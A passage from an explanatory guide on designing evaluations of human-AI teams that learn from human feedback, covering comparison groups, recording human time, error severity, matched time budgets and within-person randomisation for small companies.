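5. Continue for more than the four rounds that Paleja and colleagues used, since scores may drop before they rise.
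6. Record every minute that people spend on answering, correcting, editing and waiting.

| Comparison in the last round | What a higher score for the first would show |
|---|---|
| Learning model alone, against fixed model alone | The feedback improved the model |
| People with learning model, against people with fixed model | Refinement improved the team |
| People with learning model, against the better of people alone and learning model alone | Complementarity |
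| Unaided trials after working with the learning model, against people who always worked alone | People learned from the model |

The team should compare the groups on how harmful their errors are as well as on accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

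Developers should also compare different uses of the same amount of human time. If people spend 12 hours giving detailed feedback, the developers should also train a copy of the model on ordinary labels that took 12 hours to produce, because detailed feedback may be better than none and still be a poor use of those hours. Similarly, the people working alone could spend any time they have left on getting second opinions.

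A simple comparison needs about 64 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and few companies have that many. A small company can randomise comments instead of people. Its employee would label some comments alone, some with last quarter's model and some with the current one, in mixed order. What she learns from one model will affect her work with the other. The result will also apply only to her, but that is what a company with one employee doing this job needs. If she records how sure she is, the comments she labels alone also provide what the confidence formula requires. The developers can then calculate how well she and the model would have done under the formula, without giving her more work.
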